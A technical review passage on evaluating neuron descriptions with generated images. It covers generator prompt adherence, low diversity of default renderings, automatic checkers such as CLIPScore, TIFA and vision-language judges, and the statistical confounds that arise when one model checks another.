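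The study reports no check of whether the test images matched their prompts. At an earlier stage, Imagen generated images from the captions of photographs, and the results resembled the original photographs more than they resembled unrelated ones. This suggests that Imagen can broadly follow long prompts, producing the right kind of object in similar colours, but the fine details varied. The experimenters also noticed that the test images for one neuron, which responds to eye-like shapes, didn't show the range of background colours that the neuron tolerates.

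Because only the best image is scored, a true description can pass even if Imagen gets most of the images wrong. If just 20% of images followed their prompts, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 did. But a single wrong image can also let a false description pass. Suppose a description says "dark object on a pale background" but the neuron prefers a pale object on a dark one. If Imagen reverses the two in 10% of images, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will be reversed, and that image could score above the threshold. The comparison with random photographs doesn't rule this out, because it controls for the rotating and shifting but not for reversed colours.

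The reported success rates depend on only one image per neuron. Comparing those 643 images with their prompts, rather than checking all 9,645 images for activating descriptions, would be enough to show how many successes came from an image that didn't match the description.

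## Default images that show only one version of a concept

A generator can follow its prompt in every image and still confound a neuron test. The prompt "dog" doesn't specify breed, age or pose. If the generator produces the same ones each time, fifty correct images of dogs test the neuron on only one kind of dog.

### How narrow the defaults are

Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured how much 12 generators vary what a prompt leaves open. They used 100 everyday concepts, with prompts such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities" that name the concept but not its shape or colour. GPT-4o then answered questions about each image, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" The diversity score is the entropy of the answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

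$$\hat H=\frac{-\sum_{v}p_v\log_2 p_v}{\log_2 k}$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of images with answer $v$, and $k$ is the number of possible answers. The score is 1 if all answers are equally common and 0 if every image gives the same answer. Rassin and colleagues report one case in which 98% of the cookies were round. If we assume five possible shapes, with the remaining 2% of cookies split evenly among the other four, the score would be 0.08.

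When images came from a single prompt, as in CoSy, the average score was 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.46 for SDXL and 0.32 for FLUX.1[dev]. In 49% to 70% of cases, depending on the generator, one answer covered at least 80% of the images. A low score harms a neuron test when the generated images vary less than the photographs the description is supposed to cover. In other cases it may be accurate, as with bananas, since most real ones are yellow.

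Images of people and places also vary little. FLUX.1[dev] consistently drew "a princess at a children's party" as a white woman in a dress and tiara. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* that its images for "a portrait photo of a woman" are nearly redundant. They also generated eight images for each GenEval prompt and calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. FLUX.1[dev] averaged 2.8, on a scale from 1 (all eight identical) to 8 (nothing in common). Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found similarly little variation in SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1[schnell], two generators built for speed, in *It's Never Too Late*.

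Newer generators can produce more varied images than older ones. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), people compared the diversity of eight-image sets from five generators. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, ahead of two older Google models.

The same study suggests that a quick look at the images is a poor check of their diversity. In a pilot with sets of four images, raters answered 30% of comparisons correctly when asked only about diversity in general, and 82.5% when they knew which attribute to judge. A tester should therefore ask whether the dogs differ in breed or colour, not just whether they look varied.

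### Why generators settle on one version

One cause is that captions in the training data leave out typical attributes. A picture captioned only "banana" usually shows a yellow one. To test this explanation, Rassin and colleagues used captions that named a concept without the attribute in question, taken from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The photographs with these captions had diversity scores of 0.64 to 0.65, and images that three versions of Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions scored 0.62 to 0.68. The most common attributes in the two sets of images also largely matched. All three versions are old, so the result doesn't explain why SDXL and FLUX.1[dev] score lower.

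Guidance can narrow the images further. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

With a guidance strength $w$ above 1, the generator behaves roughly as if it drew image $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ has caption $c$. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that the images then match the prompt better but concentrate on its most typical versions.

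Suppose a training set has equal numbers of golden retrievers and borzois, but the caption is just "dog" for 80% of the golden retrievers and 40% of the borzois, because people tend to name an unusual breed. Without guidance ($w=1$), the prompt "dog" produces two golden retrievers for every borzoi. At $w=3.5$ the ratio is about 11 to 1, and at $w=7.5$ it is about 181 to 1. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of ImageNet concepts became less diverse as guidance strength increased over this range.

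Tuning to human preferences is a third cause. Developers often train an existing generator further so that its images score highly on a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an image. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) points out that the reward applies to one image at a time. If images of golden retrievers score slightly higher than images of other breeds, the generator maximises its reward by drawing only golden retrievers.

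Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compared FLUX.1[dev] before and after tuning with reinforcement learning. With one method, Flow-GRPO, the model's score for covering different art styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and its score for variety in light and colour from 0.408 to 0.168. Faces became more alike, and the GenEval score dropped from 0.66 to 0.52. The prompts named these styles and tones, so the tuned generator also became worse at departing from its default on request. The losses depend on how the model is tuned. Adding CLIP similarity to the reward brought GenEval back to 0.64 and recovered part of the variety, and another tuning method increased the coverage of styles.

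### How a default image misleads the test

Let $g_s$ be the share of generated images that show version $s$ of a concept, $r_s$ the share of real photographs of the concept that show that version, and $a_s$ the neuron's mean activation on it. The test measures $\sum_s g_s a_s$, but the neuron's mean activation on real photographs of the concept is $\sum_s r_s a_s$. These two values can differ greatly even if every generated image matches the prompt.

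In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 4 on golden retrievers and 0 on everything else, including other dogs. A describer labels it a "dog" neuron, and the generator draws golden retrievers in 48 of its 50 dog images. The mean activation is 3.84. If the other two images get the same activation as the controls, the AUC is about 0.98, almost the same as for a neuron that responds to every dog. Yet if golden retrievers make up 5% of real dog photographs, the neuron's mean activation across all those dog photographs is only 0.2.

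Oikarinen and colleagues found that CoSy's scores favour descriptions that are too narrow. Default renderings can also allow descriptions that are far too broad to pass.

A description can fail the same test if its neuron responds to a less typical version of the concept. Suppose a neuron described as "umbrella" has an activation of 4 on closed umbrellas and 0 on everything else. If half of real umbrella photographs show a closed one, the neuron's mean activation on them is 2. If the generator draws 49 open umbrellas and one closed one, the mean is 0.08 and the AUC is 0.51. The tester would reject the description as unrelated to the neuron, although adding the word "closed" would make it accurate.

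### How alike CoSy's images are

Kopf and colleagues measured how much the images in their own procedure varied. They generated 50 images for each of 50 ImageNet classes with five prompts and two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade, and compared the images by CLIP similarity.

| Prompt | SDXL images with each other | Stable Cascade images with each other | SDXL images with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
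| "a [concept]" | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Generated images of one class resemble each other much more than they resemble photographs of that class. Kopf and colleagues don't report how much the photographs resemble each other, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much less varied the generated images are.

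The close-up prompt, which CoSy uses for objects, produced the SDXL images that were closest to photographs and also the least varied. The similarity measure may explain why. CLIP similarity compares vectors of length 1, so the average similarity between two sets of images is the dot product of their mean vectors. The highest possible score would go to fifty copies of whatever image lies closest to the average photograph. Choosing a prompt by this measure therefore favors typical images, and variety doesn't raise the score. The pattern didn't hold for scenes, though, where "photo of [concept]" was the closest to photographs but not the least varied.

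A broader description doesn't necessarily produce more varied images. Kopf and colleagues started from "ladybug" and "pug" and generated 50 images for each of the wider categories that contain them, up to "entity". The similarity of the images within each set showed no relation to how general the word was. The test covered only two chains of words, but if the result holds more widely, generated images test broad descriptions least completely. Fifty images for "animal" could be as similar to each other as fifty for "pug", and would then leave out many kinds of animal.

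### What repeating the test can show

Kopf and colleagues checked whether the score depends on the random starting noise by repeating the test with ten seeds for six ImageNet classes, using the matching output neurons of ResNet-18. The mean AUC was 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. The lowest score, 0.992, was for "beer bottle", which also had the most varied images.

Like the other positive controls, the high scores support the test for these classes, but the agreement between seeds shows only that the results are repeatable. A new seed changes the starting noise but not the generator, its training data or the prompt, so the default stays the same. The invented golden-retriever neuron would score about 0.98 as a "dog" neuron with every seed, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Seeds can agree more closely as the images become less varied, and they would agree perfectly if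 the generator drew only golden retrievers. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 returns nearly the same image for certain prompts whatever the seed, and links this to memorised training images.

The effective sample size expresses how much information the images carry. Write the activation on image $i$ as $\mu+u+e_i$. Here $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation over all the ways of picturing the concept, $u$ is the shift that comes from one generator's default for one prompt, and $e_i$ is the variation between its images. Every image in the batch shares the same $u$, which makes the activations correlated. The correlation $r$ is the share of the total variance $\sigma^2$ that comes from $u$, and the variance of the mean of $n$ activations is

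$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

Independent images would give a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the $n$ correlated images are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 50 images and $r=0.5$, this is $50/25.5\approx 2$. If the activations have a standard deviation of 2, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.28 for the mean, when the true figure is 1.4. Generating more images from the same prompt hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$. Even 500 images would be worth only two.

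Spreading the images over several sources helps much more. At the same $r$, ten images from each of five sources give about as much information as nine independent images, if the sources' defaults are unrelated.

Estimating $r$ requires images from several prompts or generators, because a shift that affects every image in a batch equally can't be detected from that batch alone. The CLIP similarities in the table can't replace this estimate, since images with similar CLIP embeddings may still activate a particular neuron very differently.

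### Ways to get more varied images

To vary the view, Zaigrajew and colleagues' LINE adds one of four camera angles (extreme close-up, wide angle, aerial or low angle) and one of three kinds of lighting (cinematic, natural or studio) to each prompt. This gives 12 combinations, of which the five images per concept can cover at most five. The additions help if the neuron depends on viewpoint or brightness, but they don't vary the subject itself, so a generator that draws golden retrievers by default when prompted for a dog may still draw only golden retrievers. They can also overshadow an abstract concept, so that the image matches it less closely.

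Using several generators varies the style of the images as well as the view. For one neuron's concept, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended toward photographic images, while SDXL and FLUX.1[dev] tended toward stylised ones, and FLUX.1[dev] looked the most cinematic. But generators may share defaults because they learn from similar captions. If all five draw round cookies, most of the benefit of using five is lost. Generators with more varied output also tend to be less reliable. Across the models that Rassin and colleagues tested, diversity correlated at 0.8 with the share of images for which none of the listed answers fitted, and in most of those images the concept was missing.

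Other methods change how one generator samples its images. The simplest is to weaken the guidance, which makes the images more varied but less faithful to the prompt. Bhat and colleagues instead push the internal representations of a batch of images apart while FLUX.1[dev] is generating them. The Vendi score for eight images, a measure of their variety, rose from 2.8 to 3.6, while the average CLIP similarity to the prompt fell only from 32.4 to 32.1. Selecting the most varied and faithful 8 of 128 candidates did about as well but took nearly three times as long. The average similarity doesn't measure how many images stopped showing the concept. A higher Vendi score also doesn't guarantee variety in the attribute that matters, because the backgrounds could vary more while the animals' breeds stay the same.

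Prompts can name subtypes to vary them directly. For "dog", a language model could list 25 breeds, and the generator could draw two images of each. Recent generators are fairly well suited to this. *DIMCIM* (2025) found that larger generators, such as FLUX.1[dev], produced less varied images than smaller ones when the prompt didn't specify an attribute, but were better at drawing the attribute when the prompt named it.

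Naming subtypes adds a requirement to every prompt, so more images will be wrong. For the description "dog", this may do little harm, because a failed borzoi that looks like a greyhound is still a dog. But it misleads a tester who wants to know whether the neuron responds to borzois. Forced variety can also produce implausible images. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found this with methods that diversify the people shown for historically or culturally specific prompts, and got a better balance by using a language model to account for context.

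The tester should then report the activation for each subtype instead of only the average. In the earlier example, testing 25 breeds would show a high activation for golden retrievers and none for the other 24. This would show that "dog" is the wrong description and "golden retriever" is the correct one.

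## Checking generated images with captioners and detectors

A person looking through all the generated images would notice most of these errors, but a CoSy test of 500 neurons produces 25,000 images. Testers can use a checker for most of this work. A checker is a model that decides whether an image shows the requested concept. Each kind of checker detects some errors and misses others, and its mistakes affect the neuron's score.

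### What each kind of checker can detect

The table covers five kinds of checker as people usually run them.

| Checker | Missing concept | Added context | Binding error | Default rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | Often | No | Rarely | No |
| Free caption | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Questions made from the prompt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Object detector | If it knows the object | If it looks for the object | With a second model for colour | No |
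| Vision-language judge | Yes | If the tester asks | Yes | No |

The last column is the same for every checker because a default rendering shows up only across the whole set of images. To detect it, a tester has to count the answers about one attribute, as Rassin and colleagues did.

The simplest checker measures the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt (CLIPScore) and accepts images above a threshold. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared CLIPScore with human judgements of 1,200 images. Even with the best threshold for each task, CLIPScore agreed with people 80% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between two people. It did well on single objects and colours but poorly on counting. It is also a weak test for binding errors, because CLIP represents a prompt and the same prompt with its colours swapped almost identically.

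A CLIPScore threshold is hard to choose for a mixed set of descriptions. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. A threshold that works for photographs of dogs may therefore reject good images of woven fabric.

A captioning model writes a sentence from the image alone, and the tester compares it with the prompt. The caption can mention things that aren't in the prompt, which is how Vice and colleagues measured added objects. However, captions leave a lot out. If a caption mentions water, that is fairly good evidence that the image shows water, but a caption that omits it is weak evidence that there is none. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) note that a captioner may omit an important object and describe only the grass and trees around it. They collected human ratings of how well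 800 images matched their prompts. The best caption-based score had a rank correlation of 0.34 with these ratings, about the same as CLIPScore's 0.33.

TIFA uses a language model to list the elements of the prompt and write two questions about each. For a wet dog on a beach, these include "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" Another language model filters out unreliable questions, and a question-answering model answers the rest from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.60, and the best question-answering model gave the same answer as people to 84.5% of the questions.

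Cho and colleagues' successor to TIFA uses smaller questions and asks them in order. If the image has no motorcycle, the checker skips the question about the motorcycle's colour. Earlier checkers sometimes reported both that there was no motorcycle and that it was blue. The questions must cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. This rule is sensible for grading a generator, but it prevents the checker from detecting context that the generator adds. For the prompt "boat", the only question is whether the image contains a boat, so the checker would miss any water the generator added.

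VQAScore is the probability of a "yes" answer to a single question, whether the image shows the prompt. Li (2024) found in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* that it matched human ratings much better than CLIPScore did.

These advantages over CLIPScore may not carry over to neuron tests. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested whether checkers rank images correctly by how many errors they contain. TIFA, Cho and colleagues' method and other checkers built on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on errors that generators made naturally. A neuron test needs this kind of ranking because the checker has to separate good from bad images of the same prompt.

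### Object detectors

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. GenEval uses a detector that can recognise the 80 object categories of COCO. To check a colour, GenEval crops the image to the object, greys out the background and uses CLIP to choose among colour names. GenEval's results matched human judgments on 83% of 1,200 images, slightly more often than CLIPScore's did. It had trouble with objects that have holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art.

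The detector's fixed list of categories seriously limits its use with neuron descriptions. It can find a boat, and a tester could also use it to look for an unrequested person on the deck, but it can't find water or an astrolabe, which aren't on the list.

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that accepts any word. A language model extracts the objects from the prompt and adds synonyms and broader terms, such as "seabird" and "large bird" for "albatross". The detector searches for all of these terms, and a language model matches the detections to the original words. For colours, shapes and textures, a vision-language model answers an open question about each cropped object, such as "What color is the dress?"

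Four annotators checked 24,012 of the detector's boxes by hand and found 96.58% of them correct. This figure is the detector's precision, and the audit did not count objects the detector missed. If 100 images each contain a boat, and a detector finds 60 of the boats and labels nothing else a boat, its precision is 100%, but it makes 40 good images look like failures.

When Pramanik and colleagues removed the synonym handling, scores fell by 43% for counting, 57% for attributes and 76% for positions. Searching only for the prompt's exact words therefore seems to miss many objects. But synonyms can also make the check too lenient. If "large bird" counts as an albatross, an image of a gull may pass, and a neuron that responds to gulls would then seem to respond to albatrosses.

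Despite high precision, SANEval's overall score was not a good measure of adherence to the prompt. Its correlation with human ratings on 500 images was only 0.22, and this fell to 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues stopped rounding the average ratings. GenEval's correlation was about zero on the same images. SANEval also searches only for objects in the prompt and their synonyms, so it can report two extra suitcases when the prompt asks for three, but it can't report water that the prompt didn't mention.

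Detectors may also accept a badly drawn object. *DynEval* (2026) grades image quality together with prompt adherence because existing automatic evaluators often miss such failures or score them inconsistently.

### Accuracy changes with the generator

A checker that agreed with people when it was new can become less accurate as generators change. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of images that eight generators had made from GenEval's prompts. For five of the generators, the table compares the share of images that GenEval's checker judged correct with the share that people judged correct.

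| Generator | GenEval, % | People, % |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's automatic score is within about three points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval also ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash Image below Qwen-Image, although people rated the two almost equally.

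Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to a mismatch between new generators' images and the checker's training data. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. GenEval's checker recognised such a table from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but labelled a newer generator's table a bench. The checker may therefore reject more good images if a tester replaces SDXL with a better generator.

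Question-based checkers can drift too. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three vision-language models from different dates. Each was accurate for generators older than itself and less accurate for newer ones. Their own method, Soft-TIFA, drifted less. It has one question for each object, attribute, number or relation in the prompt, and combines the probabilities $P_i$ of the $N$ correct answers with a geometric mean:

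$$\text{score}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P_i\Bigr)^{1/N}$$

Suppose a prompt has five such elements, four with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.80, which suggests a good image, but the geometric mean is 0.54. On GenEval 2's harder prompts, a correct image had a higher Soft-TIFA score than an incorrect one in 94.5% of pairs, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

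A checker can rank images well and still overstate how many are correct, so even the Soft-TIFA score can't serve as an adherence rate. People judged 31.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures for these prompts fully correct, while the average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6%. For SDXL, the figures were 4.3% and 9.1%.

### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can answer almost any question about an image, so its accuracy depends heavily on what the tester asks. In FineGRAIN, Hayes and colleagues had the model answer open questions such as "What color is the sheep?" and used a separate language model to compare the answers with the prompt. For some kinds of error, they found that the vision-language model did worse when it also saw the prompt, because it became more likely to confirm that the image matched it.

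On prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong, this procedure agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. For a prompt describing a person hitting a drum with sand on it, only one of the five images was correct, and that image had the lowest CLIPScore and the third-highest VQAScore.

A judge model agrees with people much more often when it must mark its evidence on the image before answering. Hu and colleagues tested this in GenOlympiad on 117 difficult questions. Agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when it first drew boxes or lines on the image. Over all 365 questions in the human study, the full procedure reached 95.3% agreement. It takes about 60 model calls per image, or 1.5 million for 25,000 images, but checking most neuron descriptions would take far fewer.

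A judge can also find added context if the tester asks about it. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses the same four yes/no questions for every prompt to detect visual styles that nobody requested. A neuron tester could ask similar questions about water, sky, people, written text and white backgrounds. Since the questions don't depend on the prompt, the judge can also answer them for the control images. The tester then has both $q$ and $q_0$, the shares of generated and control images that contain water.

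### What discarding failed images achieves

Agreement with people is not enough to predict what a checker will do to a neuron test. SDXL draws a single ordinary object correctly in about 98% of images, so a checker that accepted everything would agree with people 98% of the time and remove no failures. Two separate rates are needed: the share of good images that the checker accepts, $s$, and the share of bad images that it accepts, $f$. If $p$ is the adherence rate, the checker accepts a share

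$$A=sp+f(1-p)$$

of all images, and the share of accepted images that are good is $sp/A$.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good images and 20% of bad ones. The checkers, neurons and rates from here on are invented unless a source is named. The table shows the result for three adherence rates. The AUC columns are for a correct description that has an AUC of 0.95 on good images and 0.5 on bad ones.

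| $p$ | Accepted | Good among accepted | AUC, all images | AUC, accepted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 87% | 99% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 62% | 87% | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 53% | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Discarding rejected images raises the AUC most when $p$ is 0.2, but the AUC stays far below 0.95. At that rate, bad images outnumber good ones four to one before filtering, and almost half of the accepted images are still bad. Generating more images doesn't lower that share. The tester would need to generate about 147 images to get 50 accepted ones, and only about 26 of those would show the concept.

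When $p$ is high, most of the rejected images are good. With $p=0.95$, the checker rejects 9.5% of all images by mistake and 4% correctly, so 70% of its rejections are wrong. *EPIC* (2026) describes a way to make generators follow prompts more closely. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's images that GenEval's checker had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. A high $p$ may explain part of this result, but drift in the checker or leniency in GPT-5.5 could produce the same pattern.

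A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can recover the adherence rate from the acceptance rate:

$$p=\frac{A-f}{s-f}$$

If the checker accepts 31 of 50 images, $A$ is 0.62 and $p$ is $0.42/0.7=0.6$. The 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with 14 if a person had labelled all 50 images. The estimate also depends on the error rates being right. If the checker really accepts 40% of bad images for this description, $p$ is only 0.44. The error rates should therefore come from images like those in the test, not from a benchmark.

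### Keep, discard or divide

Medical trials have a similar problem when patients don't take the drug they were assigned. A statistician can compare everyone assigned to the drug with the control group, or include only the patients who took it. A third method divides the difference between the two full groups by the share of patients who took the drug. In a neuron test, the prompt is the assignment, the concept's presence in the image is the drug, and the activation is the outcome. The tester can keep all images, keep only the accepted ones, or calculate

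$$\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{p-p_0},$$

where $\bar b$ and $\bar a$ are the mean activations on generated and control images, and $p_0$ is the share of control images that contain the concept. When $p_0$ is close to zero, this is the activation shift divided by the adherence rate. The AUC needs a slightly different correction, because its chance level is 0.5. An observed AUC of 0.77 with $p=0.6$ becomes $0.5+0.27/0.6=0.95$.

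The table applies the three methods to three neurons. Each neuron activates at 4 for the thing it responds to and 0 for everything else, and the checker is the same as before. The generator draws the mug and the boat in 60% of the images prompted for them, and the astrolabe in 10%. It draws water in 95% of the images prompted for a boat, whether or not the boat appears, and draws a clock whenever it fails to draw an astrolabe. Water appears in 10% of the control images, and the other things almost never do.

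| Description | Neuron responds to | True effect of the described concept | Keep all | Keep accepted | Divide by $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | Coffee mugs | 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Boat | Water | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Astrolabe | Clocks | 0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 36 |

Keeping all images, whether or not they match their prompts, needs no checker, but it mixes the neuron's response with the generator's reliability. The result is like the effect of prescribing a drug, averaged over patients who take it and patients who don't. A doctor may want to know that effect, but the effect of giving a generator a prompt is of little use for testing a neuron description.

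Division gives exactly the right answer for the mug and the worst answers for the other two. It assumes that the prompt affects the neuron only through the requested concept, so that a failed image acts like a control. Both false descriptions break this assumption. The prompt for a boat also adds water to the images, and dividing by 0.6 exaggerates the water's effect. A careful tester would notice that 5.7 and 36 are impossible for a neuron that never exceeds 4, but a smaller error would look plausible.

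Discarding rejected images does less damage here, but it changes which versions of the concept the test includes, because images that pass a checker tend to show the concept in an easy, typical form. Suppose the generator draws 30 open umbrellas and 10 closed ones, and the checker accepts 95% of the open ones but only half of the closed ones. The share of closed umbrellas falls from 25% to 15%. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on closed umbrellas and 0 on open ones, its mean activation falls from 1.0 to 0.6, even though all the images the checker removed were correct.

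GenOlympiad provides a real example of uneven exclusion. Its judge gives no score when it can't mark the evidence reliably, for instance because an object is very small, overlaps others or blends into the background. These failures were more common for generators with lower strict scores (rank correlation −0.92). A neuron test that dropped such images would lose many of the small and partly hidden objects.

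Choosing the best image instead of discarding the worst strengthens this selection. Li found that picking the image with the highest VQAScore from a set of three to nine raised human ratings. This makes it a good way to get one faithful image, but a neuron test also needs the less typical ones.

The rejected images are useful as a comparison group, because they come from the same prompt. Let $m_A$ and $m_R$ be the neuron's mean activations on accepted and rejected images, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_R$ the shares of good images in each group. The difference between good and bad images is then

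$$\frac{m_A-m_R}{\pi_A-\pi_R}.$$

This gives 4 for the mug neuron, 0 for the water neuron and −4 for the clock neuron, so it separates the true description from the two false ones. It amounts to sorting images by content and correcting for the checker's mistakes.

The correction works only if those mistakes don't depend on anything else that affects the neuron. The comparison would also fail if water appeared only when the boat did. Even if the tester knows $\pi_A$ and $\pi_R$ exactly, the comparison is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.6 for the mug and 1.6 for the astrolabe when using 50 images. If the generator almost never fails, there are too few bad images to compare.

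### A workable protocol

A tester could combine these checks as follows:

1. **Write the questions before measuring any activations.** Split the description into its smallest requirements and write an open question for each, without revealing the expected answer. Add a fixed list of questions about unrequested content. This list should include anything else that the neuron's high-activation photographs have in common, since those are the likeliest rival explanations.
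2. **Run the checker on the generated and control images.** The control images give $p_0$ for the concept and $q_0$ for each kind of context.
3. **Have people label a random sample.** They should not see the activations or the checker's verdicts. Four images from each of 500 descriptions make 2,000 labels instead of 25,000. If 400 of those images are bad, the margin of error for $f$ is about 4 percentage points on average over the descriptions. Individual descriptions can differ, so any whose result matters needs more labels.
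4. **Calculate the adherence rate and apply a rule set in advance.** For example, a description with $p$ below 0.5 could count as untested instead of false. The tester could then try another prompt or generator, or look for real photographs. A new generator also needs a new labelled sample, because the checker may have drifted.
5. **Score all images and accepted images separately.** If the score rises after discarding, the failed images were probably hiding a response to the concept. If it falls, the neuron may be responding to whatever the generator drew instead. Looking at the rejected images with the highest activations is a quick way to find out, and would reveal the clocks.
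6. **Report the adherence rate and the context beside the score.** For the water neuron with the description "boat", a report might give an AUC of 0.93 on all 50 images and 0.93 on the 41 accepted ones, an adherence rate of 0.89, and water in 95% of generated images but 10% of controls. The reader can then see that the generator drew the boats and that the test has not separated them from the water.

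## When one model is used to check another

A checking model can correct for a generator's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. In many neuron tests, one model does several jobs, or the different models were trained on similar data. An error that an independently trained model would have exposed can then go undetected at every stage.

A describer, a generator and a checker may all treat clocks as astrolabes, but they can't make a neuron respond to clocks. A high average activation on the images therefore still shows that something in them activates the neuron. The shared error affects whether the words match the images. Choosing descriptions because they scored well can also inflate a score, even when no model has misread anything.

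### When the describer and the test share a generator

LINE uses SDXL images to search for neuron descriptions, and CoSy then uses SDXL images to test them. If SDXL draws clocks when prompted with "astrolabe", LINE may choose "astrolabe" for a clock neuron. CoSy's test images will also show clocks, even with new random seeds, so the test will support the wrong description.

Zaigrajew and colleagues checked for this confound by running LINE's search with FLUX.1[dev] while CoSy still used SDXL. They also reported the SigLIP correlation, computed on real photographs instead of generated images. The table gives averages over six networks with 100 neurons each.

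| Describer | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX.1[dev] | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE's starting concepts only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Best other describer on each measure | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.041 |

Changing the generator removed about a fifth of LINE's lead in AUC and almost a third of its lead in MAD. Both of LINE's scores fell on all six networks. On one, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, its MAD fell to 3.51, below CLIP-Dissect's 3.63.

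The average correlation barely moved, which suggests that the two sets of descriptions are about equally good and that SDXL's advantage came from matching the test. But the average combines changes in opposite directions, including a fall from 0.081 to 0.065 on one ResNet-50 and a rise from 0.057 to 0.066 on a ResNet-18. With only 600 neurons, a difference of about 0.005, a tenth of the score, could also be missed by chance.

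Running CoSy with FLUX.1[dev] as well would give a clearer answer. The SDXL descriptions would still lead on test images generated with FLUX.1[dev] if they were better, but the order would reverse if their lead came from the shared generator. Neither version of the experiment can detect errors shared by both generators, such as a default rendering learned from similar captions.

LINE kept most of its lead in AUC when the generator changed, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect depends on the kind of test. On the two networks trained on scenes, Describe-and-Dissect had lower AUCs than LINE (0.85 against 0.93, and 0.84 against 0.94) but higher correlations (0.064 against 0.051, and 0.057 against 0.036). The shared generator is one possible reason. Another is that the AUC favours narrow descriptions and the correlation doesn't.

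### When the reported score also chose the descriptions

SIEVE discards descriptions with activation rates below the initial average, then averages the rates of those that remain. In their tests of a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues reported an average of 86.29% with this filtering and 72.87% without it.

Some of that rise is automatic, because discarding the lower values in any list raises its average. It would happen even if all the descriptions were equally good. As an invented example, suppose each description has a true activation rate of 0.73 and is tested on ten images. Some will measure higher than others by chance, and those above the average will have a mean measured rate of about 0.85. With 50 images each, that mean would be about 0.78. If the tester drew new images for the descriptions that were kept, their mean would return to about 0.73.

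The step also seems to remove real mistakes. When Ji and colleagues compared the descriptions with true class names, the step raised the similarity from 0.766 to 0.791 as measured by CLIP and from 0.419 to 0.455 as measured by MPNet, a text model. The MPNet result is stronger evidence because SIEVE uses CLIP to propose its descriptions.

The comparison with other describers is harder to interpret. With the same list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect's activation rate was 57.9%, 28.4 points below SIEVE's. Ji and colleagues don't state whether they discarded CLIP-Dissect's weaker descriptions, as they did SIEVE's. If they didn't, this filtering accounts for 13.4 points of SIEVE's lead. The two methods were almost level on similarity to the true class names, at 0.791 and 0.787 by CLIP and 0.455 and 0.446 by MPNet.

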